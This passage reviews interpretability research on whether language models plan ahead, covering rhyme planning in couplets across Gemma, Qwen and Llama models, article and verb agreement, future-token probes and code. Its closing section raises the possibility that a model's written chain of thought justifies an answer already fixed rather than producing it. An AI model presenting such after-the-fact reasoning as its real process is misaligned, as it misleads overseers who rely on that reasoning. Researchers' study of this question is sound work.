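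The models wrote 1,000 couplets in each condition, 50 for each of the 20 test lines. When steered, most models wrote the target rhyme about as often as they wrote a correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst to begin with, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B. In one example, given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

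The result could be an artefact, because words in a rhyme family might share their last token, and the vector could then be swapping one token for another without involving sound. Maar and colleagues found that between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, were single tokens. Even when a word was split, its last token often differed from those of its rhymes. Restricting the test to first lines that ended in a single-token word made little difference.

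The method is less suited to comparing models. Jacopin found that the steering vector had a length of 4.0 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 116.1 in a Gemma model with 2 billion, so multiplying both by 1.5 does not produce equally strong interventions. He did reproduce the reported effect on Llama 3.2 3B, where steering cut the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%.

Steering towards a particular word worked less well than steering towards a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to switch Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B between "night" and "light", which rhyme. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop as models grow. On this evidence, the open models' plans are much vaguer than those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which included the words "rabbit" and "habit".

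### Testing the words before the rhyme

A successful change of rhyme does not show that the earlier words prepared for it, so Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They removed the last word from the second line of a finished couplet and gave the model the rest of that line without the first line. For example, a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" is not told that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to choose "trick" or another -ick word, the wording of the line must favour that rhyme.

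Some families will turn up by chance because their words are common or suit verse. Maar and colleagues estimated this chance level from how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other families. All 23 models chose the right family more often than that. When a line had been written under steering, the regenerated word belonged to the target family about as often as it belonged to the line's own family without steering. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

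Steering a model toward a different rhyme can change its predictions early in the line. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B from an -ee rhyme to an -ight rhyme and compared the predictions token by token. In one couplet, the most probable token after the opening word "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The overall probabilities were still similar at that point but differed more later in the line.

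In Gemma2 9B, they also traced how the rhyme reaches these earlier words. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked for points around the middle of the second line where the steered and unsteered models preferred different continuations. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, accounted for most of the effect. The researchers measured this by running the model without steering but replacing these two heads' outputs with those from the steered model.

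The measure is the score of the first token in the steered continuation minus the score of the first token in the original one. A negative number means that the model prefers the original. The share recovered is

(two heads replaced − unsteered) / (fully steered − unsteered)

| Original / steered continuation | Unsteered | Two heads replaced | Fully steered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
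| "every trick" / "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "in vain" / "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "where true joy …" / "bathed in …" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "day and …" / "the ages …" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

Replacing the output of two heads reversed the model's preference in the first three couplets. In the last, it closed two thirds of the gap, but the model still preferred the original continuation.

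The tokens compared, such as "every" and "sun", come before the rhyme, so the heads help choose the words that lead up to it. Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. Yet they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line. Later MLP layers turn the information from the heads into preferences for particular words.

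This is the clearest account of backward planning in an open model's poetry. However, it rests on four couplets in one model, studied at points chosen because steering had a large effect there. Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models have similar heads.

### Does steering only change the word being rhymed with?

The steering results have a simpler explanation that doesn't require planning. Suppose the first line ends in "wing", and the researchers add a vector that makes the activation at that word resemble the one for "light". When the model later attends to that position to produce a rhyme, it picks up the sound of "light" and ends its line with "night". The intervention has then changed the model's representation of the first line, much as editing the prompt would, and the model might still be choosing its rhyme at the last moment.

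The regeneration test rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the rhyme has no influence until the last word is due. If that were so, the words before the rhyme would not make an ending from the same rhyme family more likely once the first line was removed.

The objection doesn't apply to the unsteered half of the test, because nobody has altered the first line, but the subject of the poem could produce the same result there. A first line about a bird's wing may lead to a second line about song, which makes "sing" a natural ending regardless of rhyme. The steered half largely deals with this, since the target sound changes while the text of the first line stays the same. Meaning could still have some influence. The average activation for -ight lines may carry ideas of light and darkness as well as a sound, and "light" fits after "bathed in a golden" in both meaning and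 sound. However, families such as -ip and -it have less of a shared theme, and in Gemma3 27B the steered and unsteered regeneration rates were close for each family.

Two other results suggest that the newline does more than pass on the previous word. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line. The model could still prepare for the rhyme and produce it if those tokens could attend to the newline, but it did poorly if they could attend to neither position. The researchers also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme was due. If the newline only copied the sound of the word before it, the feature should have been active in both places.

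Even this is ambiguous, because "-ight" is the sound of both the word the model has read and the word it will write. The sound stored at the newline could be a plan for the ending or a record of what the ending must match. Maar and colleagues' definition counts either as forward planning. A representation of a specific word that has not appeared in the text, such as "habit", is much harder to describe as a record. The evidence for plans for specific words comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

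The regeneration test also can't show how early the preparation begins. It removes only the last word, so the one or two words just before the rhyme could account for the whole result. A model might write half the line without planning the rhyme, then choose "in the" to lead up to "night" as a rhyme for "light". This would be backward planning, but over a few tokens rather than a whole line.

In a stricter test, Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign that Qwen-3 prepares for its rhymes. They steered the model towards a new rhyme from the end of the first line, and collected the second lines it wrote with and without steering. They then removed the last word from each of these lines and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often whether or not the line had been written under steering, so the steered wording gave no measurable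 advantage.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so only the second line's wording can guide the model to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen instead keep the new rhyme available through steering, so the model may reach it whatever the wording, and a small amount of preparation would be hard to detect. The wording could therefore favour a rhyme even if the model does not need that help to produce it. Ma and Rui found that most of the open models they patched still rely on the rhyme word in the first line while writing the second. In such models, the regeneration test shows that the coming rhyme affects some of the words before it, but not that the model had chosen its ending before the line began.

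## The case that most models choose the rhyme late

A model can easily choose a rhyme near the end of the second line. Most common sounds have several rhymes in English, so some word will usually fit both the sound and the unfinished sentence. The model can also still read the first line's last word at that point, so it loses little by waiting.

Planning is harder to learn than choosing each word when it is due. Hanna and Ameisen point out that to plan, a model has to learn both which word is coming and how to prepare for it, and that the preparation differs from task to task. They suggest that models may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss.

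Late choice can also explain much of the evidence for planning, if the model retrieves the rhyming sound early enough to prepare the last few words. But it can't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" at the newline and built the whole line around it. The dispute is over how many other models do anything similar.

If a model chooses the rhyme late, its rhyme features should affect the second line only near its end. Replacing the activation at the newline should leave the rhyme unchanged, as long as the model can still attend to the first line's last word. The opening words of the second line should not favour one rhyme over another.

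### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models produce rhymes. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, then had five smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete them. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

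Attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, traced backwards from the rhyme word, repeatedly showed the same process in the larger models. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that usually respond shortly before the end of a line of poetry became active. These caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features represented the vowel and final consonant of "stayed". The heads carried this information into the second line, where it stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

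Attribution graphs can't show why a head attended to an earlier token, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the explanation by changing the features directly. When they boosted the near-end features early in the second line, every model except the smallest reached a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. The text remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

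The researchers also tested whether the sound features at the end of the first line control the rhyme. They suppressed the original features and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. But the features represent the sound of a word the model has just read, and a model that retrieves that sound late would respond the same way.

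Their test for backward planning was mostly negative. A line written under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did. They also gave the models the steered lines, again without the last word, but turned steering off. The models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the steered wording did not strongly favor the new one. With the original wording, the models produced the original rhyme almost every time, but that comparison is biased because the sample included only couplets they had already rhymed successfully.

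Steering did change the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, but not in the two smallest, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. This suggests that the sound of the rhyme affects the middle of the line in larger models. However, boosting features to seven times their usual strength may also disturb the wording in ways unrelated to preparing a rhyme.

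A small minority of the 14B model's couplets showed more specific signs of planning. In one, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen consider such features good candidates for planning within a short phrase, but not across a whole line.

### Rhyme information that most models do not use

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan at the newline between the two lines, so that position matters most for comparison with the model. Ma and Rui examined the same position in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

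In the first experiments, a probe on ordinary text could not predict the token eight positions ahead any better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline in the largest models predicted it much better. They also outperformed probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The information was therefore concentrated at the line boundary rather than building up steadily towards the rhyme.

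This concentration increased with model size. In Gemma-3, the newline probe's advantage over a probe one token later grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8B showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did. Taken alone, these results suggest that large models in all three families plan at the newline.

Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran a model on the first version, replaced its activation at one position with the activation from the second version, and counted how often the couplet then rhymed with "fear". As controls, they replaced the activation at the last word with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both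 controls produced the new rhyme at most occasionally.

Patching every layer at the newline produced the new rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma-3 27B, but in 0 to 7% from the other 13 models. Patching the last word of the first line instead produced the new rhyme in 76% of samples from Qwen3 32B, 75% from Llama-3.1 70B and 90% from Gemma-3 12B. These three models still relied on the first line's last word while writing the second line, although a probe could also find the rhyme at the newline in the two largest.

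Patching Gemma-3 27B one layer at a time showed how it differs from the other models. At the last word, patching worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. At the newline, the effect rose at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the five pairs gave quite different results. Steering vectors, tested on many more prompts, confirmed the pattern. At the newline, they worked 85 to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40 in Gemma-3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B.

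Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that move the information. They ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attended to the last word. Patching the top three heads together did almost nothing, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the newline, which produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, or 90% of the peak effect of patching the whole newline activation. Random sets of heads had no effect.

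Gemma-3 27B therefore moves rhyme information to the newline before it starts the second line, and later relies on it there. This falls short of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Fright" and "fear" differ in sound, so the heads may carry only the sound to be matched, not a chosen last word. The experiment also did not test whether the model chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it, and the listed prompts already included the first few words of the second line. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline or responds to it only when someone patches it in.

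### Steering that changes only the first word

The work on smaller models began with a claim to have reproduced the Claude finding. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used transcoder features to suppress one rhyme and add a word with a different rhyme, intervening at one token position at a time. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, only one position produced strong effects. The first version of the paper called this position the "planning site", the term Lindsey and colleagues had used for the newline.

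But his prompts ended just before the rhyme word. One poem stopped after "And found a hidden passage", and the effective position was the prompt's last token. A feature that promotes "around" at that position can directly affect the next word, so the result does not show that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

In July 2026, Jacopin published a correction. The effect did depend on position, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the position was different. Intervening at the newline did not affect the rhyme in these models. He renamed the effective position the "commitment site". He also withdrew an exploratory analysis that had appeared to find active rhyme features at the last token, because the code had read the activations from the wrong point in each layer.

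In his follow-up paper, Jacopin tested four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six openly available sets of transcoders. Across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, adding rhyme features had the strongest effect at the last prompt token in six cases and one token earlier in the seventh. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, so the location reflects where an added feature has the most direct route to the output. However, the rhyme features had much larger effects than the random ones in the two combinations where steering could change the text.

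If a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin cut the prompts at the newline before the last line and had the models write the whole line. In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 2B, he added a feature for "around" at this newline. The line then began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the intervention. One line changed from "Her heart was filled with doubt" to "Around the town, she went about". Both versions rhyme with "about", the last word of the previous line, so the intervention changed the line's opening without changing its rhyme sound.

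With steering, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the same rhyme family as "around", compared with 21 without it. But this measure also counts a line that begins with "around" and repeats it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the added word appeared before the end, the figures were 4 with steering and 20 without. He chose this correction after seeing the results, but the measure he had chosen in advance did not show a convincing effect either.

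These experiments could have missed a plan by using the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features behind a completed line, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly promote particular words. His method favours features that make the model output a word immediately. He therefore also ran a test that didn't depend on choosing features, but only in Gemma 2 2B.

In this test he used pairs of poems that were identical through the second-to-last line, except for that line's final word. He replaced the newline activation in every layer of one poem with the activation from the other, then let the model write the last line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two newline activations were measurably different, so they contained information about the preceding word, but the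 model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

The total is low partly because the model rhymes poorly. Without patching, it produced the correct rhyme in only 357 samples, or 28%. A patch that redirected every successful rhyme would therefore have changed only about 350 of the 1,260 lines. Even so, the 11 lines that changed are only about 3% of those 350.

The patch left the preceding line's last word in place, so Gemma 2 2B's behavior is consistent with both retrieving the rhyme from that word and storing a plan there. Jacopin concludes that he did not recover a plan at the newline, and he does not claim to have ruled one out.

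### Comparing the rhyme studies

| Study | Model and size | Method | Site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Adding transcoder features | Newline | The line ended in the added word in 70% of 25 poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering with average activations | Last word of line one | Most produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme |
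| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B | Steering with average activations | Newline | Slightly weaker than steering at the last word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | Changing transcoder features | End of line one | New rhyme in about 40% of cases, with no clear preparation for it |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3 27B | Activation patching | Newline | New rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer |
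| Ma and Rui | 13 other models, 0.6B–70B | Activation patching | Newline | New rhyme in 0–7% of samples, with all layers patched |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Adding transcoder features | Newline | Added word came first in 703 of 720 lines, with no clear change in the rhyme |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Activation patching | Newline | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching |

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues base their claim that planning is universal on steering at the last word of the first line. When they steered at the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2 9B, found an effect at the newline only in Gemma3 27B.

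The main disagreement is over what the last-word result means. Maar and colleagues take it as evidence of planning because steering at that word also changes the words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui think it shows that the model is still relying on the word it has to rhyme with. Both interpretations would fit a model that retrieves the sound late and then chooses the last few words to suit it.

### Why the results differ

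Model size explains some of the differences. Within Gemma-3, patching the newline had almost no effect at 1B, 4B or 12B, but a large effect at 27B. Jacopin tested only models below 3B, so his results are weak evidence about larger ones. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the newline while Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B do not.

Every open model with a strong newline effect belongs to the Gemma family, possibly because of how these models divide text into tokens. Gemma-3 treats a comma and the newline after it as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. A separate newline token might be a convenient place to store information about the next line. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also have one and don't use it this way. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes the 27B model, which could be its architecture or its training.

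Differences between transcoders also make some of the results hard to compare. The open transcoders that Jacopin used had between ten and two thousand times fewer features than Anthropic's. In one Qwen3 model, swapping one added feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though even the larger effect left the probability below 1%. Hanna and Ameisen say that their method for finding rhyme features missed many of them. Failing to find a plan for a particular word in an open model is therefore weak evidence that no such plan exists.

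Transcoders can't explain the missing newline effect, though, because patching replaces the whole activation without requiring anyone to identify features. Patching the newline had little or no effect in 13 of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, or in Gemma 2 2B. If these models do plan a particular word, the newline alone does not seem to control it.

The choice of measure affects how strong the evidence looks. Maar and colleagues' headline figures use only the best layer and position, so they show that steering can control the rhyme but not where that control lies. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, counting a matching vowel as a success raised the highest success rate for steering from 40% to 60%. Failures can also depend on the method. Jacopin's first paper reported that six techniques without transcoders could not redirect Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, although one was a form of steering similar to the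 method that worked for Maar and colleagues. Jacopin had claimed that transcoders were necessary, but he later limited that claim to the techniques he had tried.

The choice of measure is less likely to explain why the models in the patching study differ. Ma and Rui used the same prompts and the same rhyme test for all 14 models, and the gap between 67% and 7% is much larger than the uncertainty from having only five prompt pairs.

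The main challenge to the late-choice account is that a model could store a plan somewhere other than the newline. It might choose "night" while reading "fright" and store that choice at the "fright" token, before the second line begins. Replacing the activation there would then replace both the rhyme sound and the plan. None of the experiments that changed this activation can fully separate the two.

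The available evidence suggests that at the end of a line, models store the sound of its last word rather than a rhyme they have already chosen. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, where Ma and Rui's probes also peaked. Ma and Rui consider this consistent with the early layers encoding the word the model has just read. In Qwen-3, the features at the last word mostly represented vowels and consonants, not words that could end the next line. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was active on words rhyming with "night" but not at the newline that followed.

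A plan could also be spread across several positions, so that changing one leaves enough information in the others. This seems to happen in Gemma3 27B, which prepared for its rhyme best when Maar and colleagues gave it access to both the last word and the newline. A patch at one position could miss such a plan, but that does not show that the models without a newline effect have one.

Late retrieval is the simpler explanation for most of the open models. It accounts for the importance of the rhyme word, the lack of a newline effect and the limited preparation before the rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, and probably Gemma2 9B, information about the rhyme is available earlier, but it may be only a sound. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word before the line begins still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

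### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing patching experiments change the rhyme information before the model starts writing. A more informative test would change it at different points during the second line.

Researchers could take two first lines that differ only in their last word and save the model's activations for both. They would have the model begin a second line after one of them, then replace the activations at the end of that first line with those saved from the other. They would replace the last word, any punctuation and the newline together, in every layer, so that the model could not recover the old rhyme from an untouched copy.

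If the model chooses the rhyme late, replacing the activations halfway through the second line should change the rhyme almost as often as replacing them at the beginning. If it has planned the line around the old rhyme, the later replacement should work less often, because the words already written would lead towards that rhyme. Researchers could check whether they do by removing the first line and testing which rhyme the opening words of the second line favour. They could then replace the activations at one position at a time to find where the model stores information about the rhyme.

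A second version of the experiment could test whether the model has planned a word or only remembered a sound. Both first lines would end in "fright", but the rest of their wording would lead the model to finish one couplet with "night" and the other with "light". Swapping the activations at the end of the first line between the two couplets would leave the required sound the same. If the model then switched from "night" to "light", those activations must contain something more specific than the sound. They might still represent the poem's subject rather than a chosen word, so researchers would also need to check whether other words related to light became more likely.

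Maar and colleagues tried a similar test with steering and found modest effects, but they used only one test line. A larger study could measure the effect of size by comparing Gemma-3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, and compare model families by including Gemma-2 9B, Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B. It would need no transcoders and could use the same measure of rhyme throughout.

Jacopin also proposes finding the smallest model that reproduces the whole Claude result, including features for planned words at the newline. Gemma-3 27B is an obvious candidate because its newline already affects the rhyme. But finding those features would require a transcoder that can distinguish "night" from other words with the same sound.

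## How far ahead models look outside poetry

The first line of a couplet largely determines where the second line will end and how its last word will sound. Most writing has no such constraint, so a model could plan rhymes and nothing else. Grammar provides a simpler test over a shorter distance, because some words must agree with a word just after them.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each preceded by one worked example. The expected noun needed "an" in 105 cases. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of those 105 cases in which the model wrote "an".

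A second test used small subtractions, such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". Here the model should write "is" if the answer is 1 and "are" otherwise. Every model did well on the more common forms, "a" and "are". The rarer forms separated the models by size:

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero (always wrote "a") | Failed |
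| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| 8B | Intermediate, higher than 4B | Perfect |
| 14B | Above 80% | Perfect |

The smaller models could do the subtraction. Even after the wrong verb, they nearly always gave the right number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They worked out the number when they had to write it but didn't use it to choose the verb.

In the attribution graphs for the article test, features for the expected noun were already active at "is", before the model had written the article. In the 14B model, "accountant" features activated other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero in examples a model had answered correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. In examples a model had answered wrongly, they raised the same features to five times their usual strength, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models.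 Neither change made much difference when the correct article was "a", which the models write by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

When the 4B and 8B models failed to write "an", far fewer noun features were active than when they succeeded, so these models seem to have the mechanism but use it unreliably.

One simpler explanation of the result is that the "accountant" feature happens to raise the score of "an" directly, rather than through intermediate features. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through the intermediate features.

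The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit spanning several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left". They also found that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40% of the time. This counts against the single-unit explanation because it shows that the choice of noun does not depend entirely on the article.

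These tests meet both of their conditions for latent planning, but the planned word is only two tokens away. The ability is also inconsistent. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and the models had few features for the planned noun. Results were better in Chinese, where a measure word comes before the noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest, though they used only ten sentences.

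They conclude that the models have no general planning mechanism. Models seem to learn any such mechanism separately for each task, and a model may learn one for "an" and none for couplets because choosing the right article reduces its loss more.

### Steering answers and stories

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. They wrote questions that each suggest one of 20 nouns, half of which begin with a vowel. They computed steering vectors as they did for rhymes, but near the end of each question. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

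This doesn't show that the models chose the article to suit a planned noun. Questions answered by "an eye" differ from questions answered by "a heart" in the article as well as the noun, so the vector may promote "a" directly. The noun was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced it only a fraction as often as questions that called for it did.

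A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B partly separates the two possibilities. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there". Maar and colleagues steered the model at the question mark, from the answer 3 towards the answer 1. For this question, the model then wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly, not only through the verb.

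But this question was unusual, because across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases and never changed the number. A vector that changes the verb but not the number probably encodes the verb form rather than a planned answer. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence from the feature experiments on "an".

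Hanna and Ameisen also tried to produce planning in prose over slightly longer distances. They boosted the few word-specific features they had found in couplets, such as the one for "night", while models continued short fragments of children's stories. They checked whether each continuation contained the feature's word, whether the text before the word was coherent, and whether that text had changed to suit the word.

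Some continuations passed all three tests. Steering changed one story about a girl from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". The adaptations were usually a short phrase. Steering towards "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models produced the target word and adapted the words before it more often, but even in the 14B model only 10% of continuations passed all three tests. The researchers also supplied the goals, and the models may not set such goals for themselves.

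### Reading later text from one activation

Other research measures how much information a model's activations contain about later text. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the activation at "in" helps predict "New". The paper tested whether that activation also contains information about "York" and "City".

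Their best method inserted this activation into the same model while it processed an unrelated prompt. They trained the prompt, which consisted of ten artificial input vectors, to help the model predict what came next in the original text. With the activation from a middle layer, the model predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, was correct 20% of the time.

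Two features of the test make the task easier than it sounds. The model received the correct intervening tokens, so it had already seen "New" when it predicted "York". Pal and colleagues also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence in the next token exceeded 90%, but 26% when it was below 30%. Much of what the method recovers may therefore be the rest of a familiar phrase.

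In ordinary text, information about later tokens fades within a few words. In Ma and Rui's control experiment for their work on couplets, probes became steadily less accurate as they predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from word frequencies in any layer of the three models tested, even though a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five.

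This rules out the strong claim that models routinely choose exact words well in advance, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. A model might still have vaguer expectations, such as that the next paragraph will be about horses, without having chosen the exact words.

There is some evidence for these vaguer expectations. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues patched the activation at the double line break between two paragraphs and found that it carried over significant information about the second paragraph. *ParaScopes* (2025) extended this work by training decoders to reconstruct the next paragraph from the line-break activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The patching result is stronger evidence than the decoding. But a paragraph's topic also helps to predict its first word, so representing the topic at the line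 break is useful even to a model that never looks further ahead.

The broadest claims come from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small neural-network probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
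- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its view of a factual statement would be accurate

Probes trained on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions, predicted every property tested better than chance. They also worked on prompts from a different dataset, though less accurately. Within each model family, the probes were more accurate on larger models. They predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

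Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they leave open whether the information affects what the model writes. Some of it may describe only the prompt. A hard mathematics problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty could predict the number of steps without reading a plan. Comparing the probes with chance can't rule this out. It would be better to compare them with a predictor that sees only the text of the question.

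Hanna and Ameisen do not count successful decoding as planning. In their patching test on the animal stories, the animal rarely changed. They add that the stories contain little sign of preparation for the animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" appears while a father and daughter polish their car. Many other animals could be small and curious, so the model did not need to choose the fox before it wrote those words.

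The objection applies less clearly to the other studies. Pal and colleagues never describe their result as planning, and patching a paragraph break changes the text that follows. But none of these experiments shows that a model uses the information to choose words that lead up to a later word.

### Planning in code

Code is a promising place to look for longer plans, because an early choice often commits the programmer to a particular solution. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break an activation into features instead of reproducing a computation.

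The researchers looked for features that promote a token the model will write later. They then subtracted each group of these features from the model's activations and let the model continue writing. A group counted as a plan if subtracting it changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the later token, and removed the later token altogether. If a feature mattered only immediately before the later token, they called this improvisation.

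In one exercise, the model had to write a program that sorts a list of pairs by each pair's second item. Its solution included "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", where the 1 selects the second item. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after "marks", eight tokens before the 1. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list in the wrong order. The comma is useful only if an instruction about how to sort follows it, so writing it resembles choosing "an" before "accountant", but over a longer distance.

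Nainani and colleagues applied the method to 60 exercises that the post-trained version of the model had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In some of those 36, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the model could have been copying it. In others, suppressing the features turned the output into nonsense. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single exercise, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it switched. The same method found no planning in the couplet about the carrot, which is consistent with the other results on small models and rhyme.

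Their criteria are looser than they look, because suppressing a feature strongly enough to change the next token will often lead the model to write a different program, and a later token may then disappear for reasons unrelated to planning.

Passing the test is not enough to show that a particular feature represents a plan, as another of their examples shows. The exercise asks for a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The researchers traced its plan for the "2" in that formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt, when the instruction so far was only "Write a function to find". A transformer's features can't depend on later words, so this one can't contain a plan for a formula that the instruction had not yet called for. Suppressing it did change the program, and later features may have represented a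 real plan.

The sorting example is more convincing because the suppressed feature, the changed comma and the missing "1" are consistent with one another. It suggests that even a model with two billion parameters can sometimes prepare for a token several positions ahead when the structure of the code requires it. The count of 13 exercises is a less reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

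Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. If the answer is already determined before the model starts writing, the reasoning may justify the answer instead of producing it.

Dong and colleagues asked models to explain their thinking in one short sentence and then choose one of five options. Their probes predicted the choice better than chance from activations at the end of the question, before the explanation. The choice may already have been fixed at that point. Or the activations may have encoded only a first guess, or which option fitted the question best, and the explanation could still have changed the outcome. The experiment did not replace the early representation to see whether the choice changed with it.

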